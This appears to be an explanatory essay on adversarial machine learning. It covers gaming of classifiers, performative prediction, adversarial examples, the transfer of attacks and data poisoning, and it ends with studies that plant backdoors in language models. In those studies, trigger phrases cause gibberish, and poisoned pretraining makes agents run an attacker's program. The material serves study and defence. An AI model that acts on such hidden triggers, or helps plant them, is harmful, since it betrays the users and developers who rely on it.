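Fraudsters are a small minority, but almost anyone may change their behavior in response to a rule that decides something they care about. Hardt and colleagues start with the finding that children from homes with many books do better at school. If a school admitted pupils on that basis, parents could buy an attic full of unread books, and the number of books in a home would soon be a poor predictor of school performance.

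They model this as a game with two players. An institution publishes a classifier f, which gives each set of features x a decision of +1 (accept) or −1 (reject). A person with features x can then change them to x′ at a cost c(x, x′), and she chooses the x′ that leaves her best off:

Δ(x) = argmax over x′ of [f(x′) − c(x, x′)].

Moving from rejection to acceptance is worth 1 − (−1) = 2 to her, so she changes her features only if a change that gets her accepted costs less than 2. The institution wants to judge her by her original features. If h(x) is the correct decision for those features, it wants the f that makes f(Δ(x)) = h(x) for as many people as possible. It has to publish f first, so it must predict how people will respond.

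Suppose a lender knows from old records that applicants with a credit score of at least 600 usually repay. Applicants can add up to 20 points at a cost of 1, perhaps by opening extra accounts, and any larger rise costs more than 2. If the cut-off stays at 600, applicants with a true score of 590 will add 10 points and get loans they probably can't repay. The lender might therefore raise its cut-off to 620.

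| Applicant | Original score | Cut-off at 600 | Cut-off at 620 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad risk who games | 590 | Accepted after adding 10 points | Refused, since she can reach only 610 |
| Good risk who games | 605 | Accepted without gaming | Accepted after adding 15 points |
| Good risk who doesn't game | 610 | Accepted | Refused |

If everyone games the score whenever it benefits them, the new cut-off accepts exactly the applicants who started at 600 or above, as the lender wants. But if an applicant at 610 doesn't know the trick or won't use it, the lender now refuses them, while accepting a slightly riskier applicant who started at 605 and gamed the score.

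Even good applicants who do game the score are worse off, because they now bear a cost to get the acceptance they used to get without one. Milli and colleagues define the social burden as the lowest cost at which a person who deserves acceptance can get it, averaged over all such people. If one in ten of the lender's good applicants scores between 600 and 619, the new cut-off raises the social burden from 0 to 0.1. Milli and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of costs, an institution that makes its decisions more accurate despite gaming always increases this burden.

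The burden can also fall unevenly. In a sample of 301,536 US credit scores, Milli and colleagues found that among borrowers who repaid, Black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers. A higher cut-off therefore widened the gap between the two groups' burdens. The scores were real, but the researchers had to assume how hard it is to raise one. Unlike an army that makes life harder for enemy tank crews, a lender that does the same to good borrowers may lose them.

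The best cut-off is easy to find in this example because everyone who games the score aims for the same number. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for a family of costs with this property. For costs in general, they show that even getting close to the best classifier is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every large case. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that, under a standard assumption about computation, even finding a classifier that no small change would improve can be intractable.

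Björkegren and colleagues tested how much this matters with 1,557 people in Kenya, where lenders use records of how people use their phones to decide on credit. Their app collected similar records and paid people according to what it guessed about them. Some could earn up to 1,000 shillings if it guessed they had a high income. In separate trials, the researchers paid people to change particular habits and measured how hard each change was. People found it easier to change how many messages they sent than how many they received, and easier to change the average length of their calls than how much the length varied.

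The researchers then built a model that relied less on habits that were easy to change. When participants learned the rule, standard models lost 23 per cent of their predictive performance on average, compared with about 8 per cent for the new model. Borrowers might try harder for a real loan, which is worth more than these rewards, but few would have the rule explained to them.

### Google Flu Trends and predictions that change their target

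Predictions from commercial data can go wrong even when nobody is gaming the data. Google Flu Trends used people's Google searches to predict the share of US doctor visits for flu-like illness that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) would report. *The Parable of Google Flu* recounts that, in February 2013, news broke that its predictions were more than double the CDC's figures. Its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in late August 2011.

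Part of the trouble was how the developers chose the search terms. They looked through 50 million for those that best matched 1,152 data points. With so many candidates, some will match by luck or because they are popular in winter, and the developers had to remove searches about high school basketball by hand. The first version missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which came outside the usual flu season.

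Google was also changing its search engine. By June 2011 it was suggesting extra search terms to users, and by February 2012 it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as "fever" and "cough". Both changes could have increased searches about flu even if flu had not become more common. *The Parable of Google Flu* uses the term "blue team dynamics" for cases where a platform alters the data by changing its own service. It uses "red team dynamics" for cases where users manipulate the data for their own ends. For example, political campaigns try to make their candidate trend on Twitter because they know journalists are watching.

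Nobody has shown that Flu Trends failed because users tried to mislead it, and they had little to gain by doing so. The blue-team explanation fits the finding that searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, rose and fell with the system's errors. But outsiders could not confirm it, because Google never published the 45 search terms that the system used.

Flu Trends could be checked against a trustworthy count, which an army usually lacks. The CDC's reports arrived about two weeks late, but a simple forecast based on them had an average error of 0.31 percentage points, compared with 0.49 for Flu Trends. Combining the two reduced the error to 0.23.

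A prediction can change what happens. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that expects a borrower to default and so charges her a higher interest rate. The higher payments make her more likely to default. Traffic forecasts can instead make themselves wrong, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) point out in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*. Drivers who hear that a road is clear switch to it and fill it up.

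Perdomo and colleagues replace the fixed data distribution of ordinary theory with D(θ), the distribution that results when an institution uses a model with settings θ. A model is stable if it is the best fit to the data it produces. Suppose 5 per cent of a group of borrowers would default if the bank predicted no risk, and each percentage point of predicted risk adds half a point to the actual risk. If the bank predicts 5 per cent, 7.5 per cent will default. If it retrains and predicts 7.5 per cent, 8.75 per cent will default. With repeated retraining, the predictions approach 10 per cent, the only prediction that matches the default rate it produces.

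Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles down like this if changes in the model affect the data weakly enough, given some technical conditions on how the bank measures error. But a stable model need not be a good one. The bank sees 10 per cent of its borrowers default, as predicted, and it cannot tell from its data that fewer would have defaulted at a lower interest rate.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) suggests that a bank could deal with the interest-rate effect by predicting default risk separately for each rate. Customers who alter their finances to suit the model are harder to deal with, though the theory still covers them, since strategic classification is a special case of performative prediction. But the basic theory does not cover an enemy who keeps learning, because it assumes that the same model always produces the same data. An army that withdraws a program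 and brings it back a year later may face tank crews who have become much better at hiding.

### Why opponents do less damage in commerce

Most people who supply commercial data don't care whether the learner is right. That helped Media6Degrees notice the fraud in its data, because it could compare the sudden jump with a long record of normal behaviour. Sculley and colleagues likewise found that the vast majority of advertisers act in good faith. This majority is less help to a program that looks for scams, because someone has disguised the cases it has to find. Google's scam detectors therefore resemble an army's tank detector more than Google's click predictor does.

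Companies can also punish people who cheat. Google can suspend an advertiser, ask for proof of identity before running an ad, and sue fraudsters. It suspended 12.7 million advertiser accounts in 2023, 39.2 million in 2024 and 24.9 million in 2025, according to PPC Land. Google attributes the fall in 2025 to more precise enforcement, so we can't tell from these figures whether there are fewer swindlers. Some of them may open new accounts, although identity checks make that harder. An army can't use penalties like these to stop an enemy tank crew from using decoys.

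A single error also usually does the company little harm. One fake click wastes a little of an advertiser's money, and one fake review among a thousand barely changes an average rating. The people affected may lose much more, as when a creditworthy borrower can't get a loan or a patient believes a false medical ad. But a lender can usually absorb the losses from a few hundred bad loans while it works out how applicants are gaming its score, and every default gives it a correct label for training the next model.

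## Why does an accurate classifier fail when an opponent chooses its inputs?

Ordinary training gives weight to every feature that helps a classifier predict, even if an opponent could easily change it. Passive data show how often a patch of heat or a straight edge appears with a tank, but not how hard it would be for the crew to remove it. A crew that wants to evade the classifier can change whichever features are easiest to change, and a classifier with an excellent test score may depend heavily on those features.

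### A tank detector with 101 features

Suppose an army measures 101 features of every vehicle it photographs, and wants to tell targets (tanks) from non-targets (lorries). One strong feature, say engine heat, averages +1.5 for targets and −1.5 for non-targets. The other 100 features are weak, say small details of texture and colour, and each averages +0.2 for targets and −0.2 for non-targets. Every feature varies around its average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, independently of the others. Tanks and lorries are equally common.

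A weak feature is almost useless by itself. If the army called a vehicle a target whenever one such feature was above zero, it would be right on only 57.9 per cent of targets. But a hundred weak features together are very informative. The rule that makes the fewest errors multiplies each feature by its average for targets and adds up the results:

S = 0.2(x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₀₀) + 1.5x₁₀₁.

It calls the vehicle a target if S is above zero. The weights come from the ratio of how probable the measurements are for a target to how probable they are for a non-target. The logarithm of that ratio is 2S. A learner with plenty of passive data will learn weights close to these.

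For an average target, the weak features contribute 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 to the score S and the strong one contributes 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, for a total of 6.25. The variance of S is the sum of the squared weights, 100 × 0.2² + 1.5² = 6.25, so its standard deviation is 2.5. The average target therefore scores 6.25/2.5 = 2.5 standard deviations above the cut-off. Because the scores follow a bell curve, 99.4 per cent of targets score above the cut-off. By symmetry, the rule is also right on 99.4 per cent of non-targets.

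Now the enemy shifts every feature of his tanks by 0.3 towards the non-target side. The average of each weak feature falls from 0.2 to −0.1, and that of the strong feature falls from 1.5 to 1.2. The average score becomes

100 × 0.2 × (−0.1) + 1.5 × 1.2 = −2 + 1.8 = −0.2.

The spread stays at 2.5 because every tank's score has moved by the same amount. The average tank now scores 0.08 standard deviations below the cut-off, and the rule catches only 46.8 per cent of the tanks.

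For a rule that uses only the strong feature, the mean score starts 1.5 standard deviations above the cut-off, which gives 93.3 per cent. The shift reduces this to 1.2 standard deviations, which gives 88.5 per cent. The middle row of the table shows the same calculation for the weak features alone.

| Features used | Targets caught, undisguised | Targets caught after the shift | Non-targets judged correctly |
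|---|---|---|---|
| All 101 | 99.4% | 46.8% | 99.4% |
| The 100 weak ones | 97.7% | 15.9% | 97.7% |
| The strong one | 93.3% | 88.5% | 93.3% |

The shift lowers the average score by 6.45, and the weak features account for 6 of that. Each weak feature's average for tanks was so close to zero that a shift of 0.3 pushed it past zero, so the feature now counts as evidence that the tank is a lorry. The strong feature's average fell by only a fifth. A test on held-back passive data would not reveal this problem, and the army would pick the 101-feature rule because it scores 99.4 per cent on that test.

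The 101-feature rule could even be the right choice. The one-feature rule raises about eleven times as many false alarms, and it catches more targets only if the enemy disguises more than about one in eight of them. If the enemy can't shift the targets' features by more than about 0.13, the 101-feature rule catches more targets even when he disguises them all.

Some older advice favours relying on many features. *Security Matters* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2018), a survey of the field, reports that several researchers warned against putting too much weight on any single feature, and that some thought reducing the number of features made a classifier easier to evade. In the tank example, they would be right about an enemy who can hide his engine heat completely but can't alter anything else. If his tanks' engine heat looks just like a lorry's, the one-feature rule catches 6.7 per cent of them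 and the 101-feature rule catches 75.8 per cent. So the better rule depends on what the enemy can alter, which the army can't work out from passive data. Björkegren and colleagues likewise needed separate trials to learn which phone habits were easy to change.

### Small changes to photographs

Researchers found this weakness in image classifiers before they could explain it. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change to a picture that would make a neural network give a wrong answer of their choice. They made AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, label a series of photographs as ostriches. The changes averaged about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, and people could hardly see them.

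Random changes to an image do far less harm than changes chosen to fool the classifier. On handwritten digits, chosen changes averaging about 0.06 made a classifier misread every digit. Random noise about sixteen times as large made the digits hardly readable for people, yet the classifier still got half of them right. Szegedy and colleagues guessed that the harmful images were extremely rare but scattered everywhere, like the rational numbers among the reals.

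Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a simpler explanation, which is the arithmetic of the tank example. If a classifier computes a weighted sum w·x and an opponent adds a change r to the input, the sum changes by w·r. Suppose he can change each of n inputs by at most ε, and the weights have an average size of m. If he pushes every input in the harmful direction, the sum moves by

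ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn.

No single input has changed by more than ε, but the total change grows with n, and a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 inputs. Random changes, by contrast, mostly cancel out. If each feature of the enemy's tanks moved by 0.3 in a random direction, the 101-feature rule would still catch 99.2 per cent of the tanks.

To test the idea, Goodfellow and colleagues used logistic regression, the method behind Google's click predictor, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6 per cent on ordinary digits and 99 per cent after they had changed each pixel by up to 0.25. The digits are almost pure black and white, so people can still read them after such a change. Neural networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, but many respond to small changes much as one does, and one network got 89.4 per cent of its altered digits wrong. Its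 average confidence in those wrong answers was 97.6 per cent, so an army couldn't have caught the errors by setting aside the cases its program was unsure about. Another type of network was less confident when it was wrong, but it handles ordinary variation badly.

They also found that wrong answers fill broad, continuous regions rather than the scattered points the earlier paper had suggested. An opponent therefore only has to change the input in roughly the right direction and by a large enough amount, which is much easier than hitting an exact point. But the adding up of many small changes can't be the whole explanation, because, as Li and colleagues point out, other researchers have fooled networks by altering a single pixel.

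Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that in some problems no classifier can do well both with and without an opponent. Their setting resembles the tank example, except that the strong feature is right 95 per cent of the time. The opponent can shift the weak features far enough to make them look exactly like those of the other class.

A tank with a correct strong feature and disguised weak features looks exactly like one of the 5 per cent of lorries whose strong feature wrongly suggests a tank and whose weak features are undisguised. A classifier that is 99 per cent accurate on ordinary data can misclassify at most a fifth of those lorries, so it can recognise at most a fifth of the disguised tanks. Those tanks make up 95 per cent of all tanks, which limits its accuracy against this opponent to 19 per cent. More passive data would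 not raise this limit, which applies even to a classifier built with perfect knowledge of the distribution. The shift needed to disguise the weak features also shrinks as their number grows. With 10,000 of them, shifts of 0.06 would be enough to reduce the accuracy of a rule that relied on them from over 99 per cent to under 1 per cent.

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that once such an opponent has shifted the weak features that far, the input really is more likely to belong to the other class, so the classifier's answer is reasonable. The paper acknowledges that this depends on how one defines an error. The objection has some force for pictures, whose correct label may depend only on what they look like. But a disguised tank can still fire, so calling it a lorry is an error even if it was reasonable.

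### Fragile features

The worked example assumes that the weak features are real differences between the classes. Image classifiers might fail for some other reason, such as flukes in the training set. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment designed to test whether they do.

They first define their terms. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature f is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero after an opponent has made the worst change r that the threat model allows:

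E[min over r of y·f(x + r)] > 0.

A feature that is useful but not robustly useful is fragile (Ilyas and colleagues call it "non-robust"). In the tank example, this average falls from 0.2 to −0.1 for a weak feature and from 1.5 to 1.2 for the strong one, so only the weak feature is fragile. Ordinary training rewards a feature for being useful, whether or not it is fragile.

The experiment used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. For each training picture, the researchers chose a category at random, changed the picture slightly so that an ordinary classifier would put it in that category, and relabelled it to match. A photograph of a dog might still look like a dog to people but be labelled "ship". They then trained a new classifier on only these pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

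To a person, the labels in this training set look like nonsense. The classifier trained on it still got 63.3 per cent of ordinary photographs right, compared with 95.3 per cent after normal training and 10 per cent for guessing. The small changes must have contained patterns that go with ships in ordinary photographs. Traces of visible features might explain a little of this result. In a harsher version, all pictures of a category got the same wrong label, so any traces of visible features would have lowered the score, but the classifier still got 43.7 per cent right.

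Fragile features may be less alien than this makes them sound. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many are small parts of things people also use, such as a cat's whiskers, and treats them as entangled with recognisable features rather than as accidents of the data set. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) found that averaging the changes that fool several networks revealed recognisable shapes, including a frog. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), however, questions whether the patterns are useful in general, because if they were, a system should be able to learn good representations of images from them alone.

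Some successful attacks use no fragile feature and only exploit a quirk of one network. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, estimated how common such attacks are. They trained four more copies of a CIFAR-10 classifier, which differed only in their random starting points, and tested them on the pictures that had fooled the original. If the attack on a picture hardly changed the copies' outputs, it had probably exploited a quirk of the original.

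| Largest change to any pixel value, out of 255 | Original's accuracy under attack | Share of successful attacks that hit a quirk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| 3 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| 8 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

So quirks explain most of the successes of the smallest changes but almost none of the successes of larger changes. The photographs and networks are both small by 2026 standards, and the percentages could be quite different for large models that handle both images and text.

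Removing fragile features from the data is hard. Ilyas and colleagues made a version of CIFAR-10 that was meant to contain only robust features, and ordinary training on it produced a fairly resistant classifier. But when Crawford and colleagues repeated this with changes of up to 8 out of 255, the resulting classifier was right on only 2.0 per cent of attacked pictures, compared with 61.6 per cent for a network trained directly against such attacks. The classifier had apparently learned new fragile features from the cleaned pictures.

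### Printed patterns

In all these experiments, the researchers edited the pixel values of a digital image. A tank crew can change only the tank itself, because the enemy takes the picture.

An opponent can also fool a classifier by changing a physical object. Goodfellow shows a stop sign that Eykholt and colleagues altered in 2017 so that a classifier would misread it. A sign is convenient for such a test because it is flat and drivers see it from roughly the same side. A printed pattern has to work from different distances and angles and in different light, even though the printer and the camera both distort its colours.

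A detector that views its target from the air is even harder to fool. If each pixel covers 30 centimetres of ground, a tank seven metres long is only about 23 pixels long, and any detail much smaller than a pixel blends into its surroundings. The fine adjustments that work on a digital file would disappear, though broad patches of colour would not. A drone can also circle the tank and photograph it from several sides. Suppose a pattern produces the full shift of 0.3 from half of all angles and no shift from the rest. The 101-feature rule would then catch about 73 per cent of tanks from a single photograph. A drone could raise that figure by taking a second photograph from another side, but a missile that gets only one look could not.

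### Why the same change fools different classifiers

An opponent rarely has a copy of the classifier he wants to fool. He may not need one, because a change that fools one classifier often fools others, which researchers call transfer.

Szegedy and colleagues split 60,000 training digits into two halves. They trained two networks of different designs on the first half and a third on the second, then tested whether test digits altered to fool one network also fooled the others. When the changes averaged 0.1, digits made to fool one of the first two networks also fooled the other 96 to 98 per cent of the time. Digits made to fool a network trained on one half fooled networks trained on the other half 22 to 50 per cent of the time. Random noise of the same size caused errors less than 3 per cent of the time. Smaller changes transferred much less well, and at about 0.06 they fooled networks trained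 on the other half only 5 to 8 per cent of the time.

Different classifiers also tend to make the same mistake. Goodfellow and colleagues gave the same altered images of digits to a neural network and a much simpler classifier. When both were wrong, they chose the same digit 84.6 per cent of the time.

Fragile features explain well why attacks transfer between networks. If a pattern is correlated with tanks, every learner that sees enough tanks will find it and give it some weight. Ilyas and colleagues found support for this when they trained five network designs on their mislabelled pictures. The designs that learned most from the fragile features in those pictures were also fooled most often by transferred attacks.

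In the tank example, the enemy needs to know only which direction to push each feature, not the army's weights. Suppose he photographs 50 of his own tanks and 50 lorries and compares their averages. His estimates will be rough, with a standard error of 0.1, but he will get the direction right for about 98 of the 100 weak features. If he then shifts each feature by 0.3 in the direction he estimated, the army's rule will catch about 51 per cent of his tanks, compared with 46.8 per cent if he had perfect knowledge.

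Public data sets make the enemy's work easier. If an army trains its detector on public photographs, the enemy can train his own detector on the same photographs and test disguises on it in private. Szegedy's results with digits suggest that this is a big advantage, since transfer was at least 96 per cent between networks with the same training data and at most 50 per cent otherwise. The enemy can do better by training several detectors. In an experiment by Liu and colleagues that Goodfellow cites, pictures made to fool four networks also fooled a fifth, which got only 0 to 6 per cent of them right, depending on which network was the fifth. The changes to those pictures were about ten times as large as the changes to the ostrich pictures.

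An army can make transfer less reliable by keeping its data secret, as Ukraine tries to do with its combat footage. But secrecy can't prevent transfer altogether, because the secret pictures show the enemy's own tanks, which the enemy can photograph at any time.

### Would a real opponent bother?

Many security researchers think experiments with tiny changes to inputs have little to do with real attacks. Gilmer and colleagues argue in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) that anyone who studies a kind of attack for security reasons should give at least one convincing example of a real system and a motivated attacker bound by the rules the study assumes. Such an example is hard to think of for invisible changes. A spammer doesn't care whether his message looks altered, as long as it gets through and people still buy from him. *Adversarial Machine Learning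 for Social Good* (2023) adds that the classifier is only one part of the system a real attacker has to get past.

Goodfellow, who helped to start this research, calls the tiny changes a "toy game" and says they are not a current security problem. Researchers like them because they can assume that a small enough change leaves the right answer the same. Otherwise, somebody would have to look at each altered picture again to count the classifier's errors.

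Computer networks provide the best evidence about what attackers do. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese and colleagues looked for real attackers who compute gradients, which show the direction to change each input to do the most harm, but couldn't identify any. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about programs that look for intruders in network traffic. Outsiders can't see inside these programs, which aren't built to answer their queries, and many features of network traffic can't change independently. Simple changes made blindly are more practical because they require no knowledge of the program.

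This is decent evidence that such attacks are rare, but the selective labels problem weakens it, because an intruder who computed his changes carefully and got in unnoticed would not appear in anyone's records. A state at war also has more time, money and expertise than most criminals.

The better reply is that crude changes exploit the same dependence on weak features. An enemy who knows nothing about the army's rule might throw a net over his tank. Suppose the net shifts all 100 weak features by 1.0 and leaves the engine heat unchanged. If 65 of the shifts lower the score, by a total of 13, and the other 35 raise it by 7, the average score falls from 6.25 to 0.25 and the rule catches 54 per cent of the tanks. That is nearly as bad for the army as the carefully computed shift of 0.3, because the net's larger shifts make up for their lack of precision. The one-feature rule would still catch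 93.3 per cent. A crude change does, however, have to lower the score through more features than it raises it. If the net had shifted each weak feature by 1.0 in a random direction, the 101-feature rule would typically have caught about 96 per cent.

Crawford's results give this reply some support, since larger changes depended almost entirely on features that all the copies shared. But the researchers computed those changes too, and a net is a much blunter tool, so the results don't settle the matter.

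Not every successful disguise exploits a fragile feature. A crew that drives its tank into a barn has hidden it from every classifier and every human observer, and different training wouldn't have helped the army see it. The army could tell the two cases apart by showing the same photographs to trained people. If they can still find the tank and the program can't, the program was probably relying on features that the crew could easily change.

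## What happens when an opponent can add to the training data?

An opponent can poison a classifier by getting false examples into its training set. This can make the classifier wrong about every tank of a certain kind, whereas a net over a tank can fool it only about that tank. The opponent can be far from the battlefield when the classifier fails. Poisoning is possible wherever developers train on data from people they can't vet, such as people who write web pages or the crews of enemy vehicles.

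Someone who poisons training data may want to cause general damage, cause a particular error or plant a hidden trigger. General damage makes the system worse at everything, perhaps so that the army stops using it. A particular error might be mistaking a new type of missile launcher for a lorry. A hidden trigger, or backdoor, is a signal that makes the system fail when it appears, though the system works normally the rest of the time. For example, a certain painted symbol might make the system classify any vehicle as a lorry. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes attacks across this range.

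The army would detect general damage by testing on clean data, but it would detect the chosen error only if the test set included the launcher. It would almost never find the trigger this way, because only the opponent knows which symbol to try.

### A few false readings

Suppose a roadside sensor counts the vehicles that pass each hour, and all of its 1,000 readings are 10. An opponent changes ten of them to 1,000. The total is now 990 × 10 + 10 × 1,000 = 19,900, so the mean is 19.9. He has nearly doubled the mean by falsifying 1 per cent of the data, and he could have done the same with a single reading of 9,910. The median, the middle value when the readings are in order, stays at 10 until he falsifies half the readings.

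Many training methods behave like the mean, because they add up a contribution from every example and an extreme example can contribute a lot. Statisticians call the median a robust estimator, and methods like it are one defence against poisoning, though they don't remove the damage entirely. If genuine readings follow a bell curve and 10 per cent of all readings are falsely high, the median rises by about 0.14 standard deviations, however extreme the false values are.

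### The Kearns–Li bound

Even the best possible learner can tolerate only so much poison. In 1985 Valiant extended his theory to cases where each example has a fixed probability of coming from an opponent, who can make it anything he likes. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, then proved that no learner can guarantee an error below ε if the opponent's share of the examples is at least

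ε/(1 + ε).

For an error of 10 per cent, that share is 0.1/1.1, or 9.1 per cent.

The proof describes two situations that produce identical data. Suppose a tenth of the enemy's tanks and a tenth of his lorries travel under nets. One group uses green nets and the other brown, but the army doesn't know which colour goes with which vehicle. Its training set looks like this:

| Label in the training set | No net | Green net | Brown net |
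|---|---|---|---|
| "Tank" | 900 tanks | 100 | 100 |
| "Lorry" | 900 lorries | 100 | 100 |

If the green nets cover tanks, the opponent has supplied the brown-netted "tanks" and the green-netted "lorries". If the brown nets cover tanks, he has supplied the green-netted "tanks" and the brown-netted "lorries". In both cases 100 of every 1,100 examples (9.1 per cent) are his and the army sees the same table, so it has to guess which nets cover tanks. A wrong guess misclassifies 10 per cent of the tanks and 10 per cent of the lorries. If the army avoids missing any tanks by calling everything under a net a tank, it still gets 10 per cent of the lorries wrong. A million more examples in the same proportions wouldn't show which nets cover tanks.

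Careless mistakes do much less harm than malicious ones. If tired annotators mislabelled 30 per cent of vehicles at random, about 70 per cent of the netted tanks would still be labelled "tank", and with enough examples the army could see which colour went with tanks. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) restates the general result that many efficient learners can reach any accuracy short of perfection if random errors affect fewer than half the labels, whereas an opponent's share of the data sets a rough minimum on the error.

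Almost all of the bound's assumptions are worst-case. The opponent knows the true rule, the distribution and the learner's internal state, and has unlimited computing power. The learner has to succeed on every distribution, including one where exactly a tenth of each class is ambiguous. If only one vehicle in a hundred had a net, the same trick would cause an error of 1 per cent.

The learner also has no examples it can trust. If the army had photographed 50 enemy tanks itself, there would be a 99.5 per cent chance that at least one had a net, and that photograph would settle the question. The bound therefore applies to learning from unverified data alone.

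Kearns and Li also give a more encouraging result for the finite classes of rules they study. A learner with enough data can keep its error below ε if the opponent supplies less than ε/4 of that data, although finding a good enough rule may take impractically long. An opponent who supplies 1 per cent of the data could then cause an error of at most about 4 per cent, as long as future cases come from the original distribution.

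### Early attacks on spam filters

Spam filters in the early 2000s scored each word by how often it appeared in spam and in genuine mail. When spammers changed their wording, designers retrained the filters on the new messages. A filter could then learn that a misspelling such as "che4p" was a sign of spam, as Biggio and colleagues describe. But retraining also let spammers write part of the training set, which gave them a chance to poison the filter.

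Suppose a filter learns from 10,000 spam messages and 10,000 genuine ones. The word "meeting" appears in 50 of the spam messages and 500 of the genuine ones, so it is good evidence that a message is genuine. If spammers add "meeting" to another 2,000 spam messages and recipients correctly mark them as spam, the word will appear in 2,050 spam messages and 500 genuine ones. The filter will now count it as evidence of spam, and real meeting invitations may end up in the junk folder.

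Stern, Mason and Shepherd at Dalhousie University tested something similar in 2004 by adding common English words to the spam they used for training and testing. The share of flagged messages that really were spam fell from 84 to 67 per cent in one test and from 94 to 84 per cent in another.

Cruder attempts mostly failed. John Graham-Cumming reported the same year that when he padded spam with random words, only 0.04 per cent of it got through. In 2005 Lowd and Meek did get spam past a filter by adding words typical of genuine mail, but retraining the filter stopped those attacks, even when the new training data contained the attackers' messages. It probably helped that recipients supplied the labels, because spammers could choose the words in their messages but couldn't easily make people mark spam as genuine. All these attacks were researchers' experiments, so they are weak evidence about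 how often spammers poisoned filters in practice.

### The 250-document study

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn mostly from text that nobody has checked. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text, much of it from the web. In post-training, developers use a smaller set of selected examples to turn the model into a helpful assistant. Researchers used to assume that to poison a model, an attacker would have to control a fixed share of its pretraining text, such as 0.1 per cent, or 260 million tokens for a model trained on 260 billion.

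*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, challenged this assumption. The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Each model was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest was trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random into the training text. They also trained the two smallest models on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran each setup three times, for 72 models in total.

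The poisoned documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. A hundred documents weren't enough, but 250 worked at every model size. Those 250 made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is roughly how unpredictable a text is. An increase of 50 means noticeably worse text, and the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200.

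A likely reason the number of documents would matter more than their share is that ordinary text doesn't contain the trigger. Google's click predictor adjusts a feature's weight only when that feature is present, so a million cases without it don't change the weight. Language models don't separate features this cleanly, because the same parameters serve many purposes, but clean text still offers little direct evidence against a link between the trigger and gibberish. By contrast, every genuine reading pulls the sensor's mean back towards 10.

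The result is also compatible with Kearns and Li's mathematics, which concerns error on cases from the original distribution. The poisoned models make almost no extra errors on those cases because the trigger almost never occurs in them, but an attacker who knows the trigger can present it at any time.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a trigger that switched a model from English to German. They also found it in fine-tuning, the later stage of training. When they trained an existing chatbot to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than whether there were 1,000 or 100,000 clean ones.

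The results cover only what Anthropic describes as simple backdoors for "low-stakes behaviors". Teaching a model to produce gibberish is probably easier than teaching it to carry out a complicated plan. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor that made models switch to German. The study didn't test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives realistic post-training, and its largest model is small by 2026 standards.

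### Triggers that survive post-training

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026), a follow-up, deals directly with survival. The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, up to 0.1 per cent of them poisoned. They then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that carries out tasks by running commands on a computer. The trigger was meant to make the agent download and run an attacker's program.

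The backdoor survived, and with the largest model and the best-designed poison, the agent issued the harmful command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7 per cent of the test requests. The figure was 51.9 per cent for the middle model and 13.1 per cent for the smallest, so larger models were more vulnerable. The trigger was an ordinary kind of file path that a victim's own request might contain. A rare string of symbols worked much less well as a trigger, with a success rate of 10.5 per cent in the largest model.

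In the 92.7 per cent figure, a request counts as a success if any of 32 tries works, so the average success rate could be as low as 8 per cent per try. But an attacker may get many tries if thousands of people use the agent. The developers would also have little warning, because without the trigger the agents issued the command in at most 0.06 per cent of samples, and after pretraining the poisoned models scored within one percentage point of clean ones on standard tests.

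The experiment doesn't show that 250 documents could do the same. A share of 0.1 per cent is 100 million tokens, about 240 times as much text as the 250 documents contained. The largest model still responded to the trigger occasionally when the share was 0.0005 per cent, or 500,000 tokens, which is close to the 420,000 tokens in the earlier study's 250 documents. But Hu and colleagues kept the amount of training text fixed, so they didn't test whether the number of poisoned documents or their share matters.

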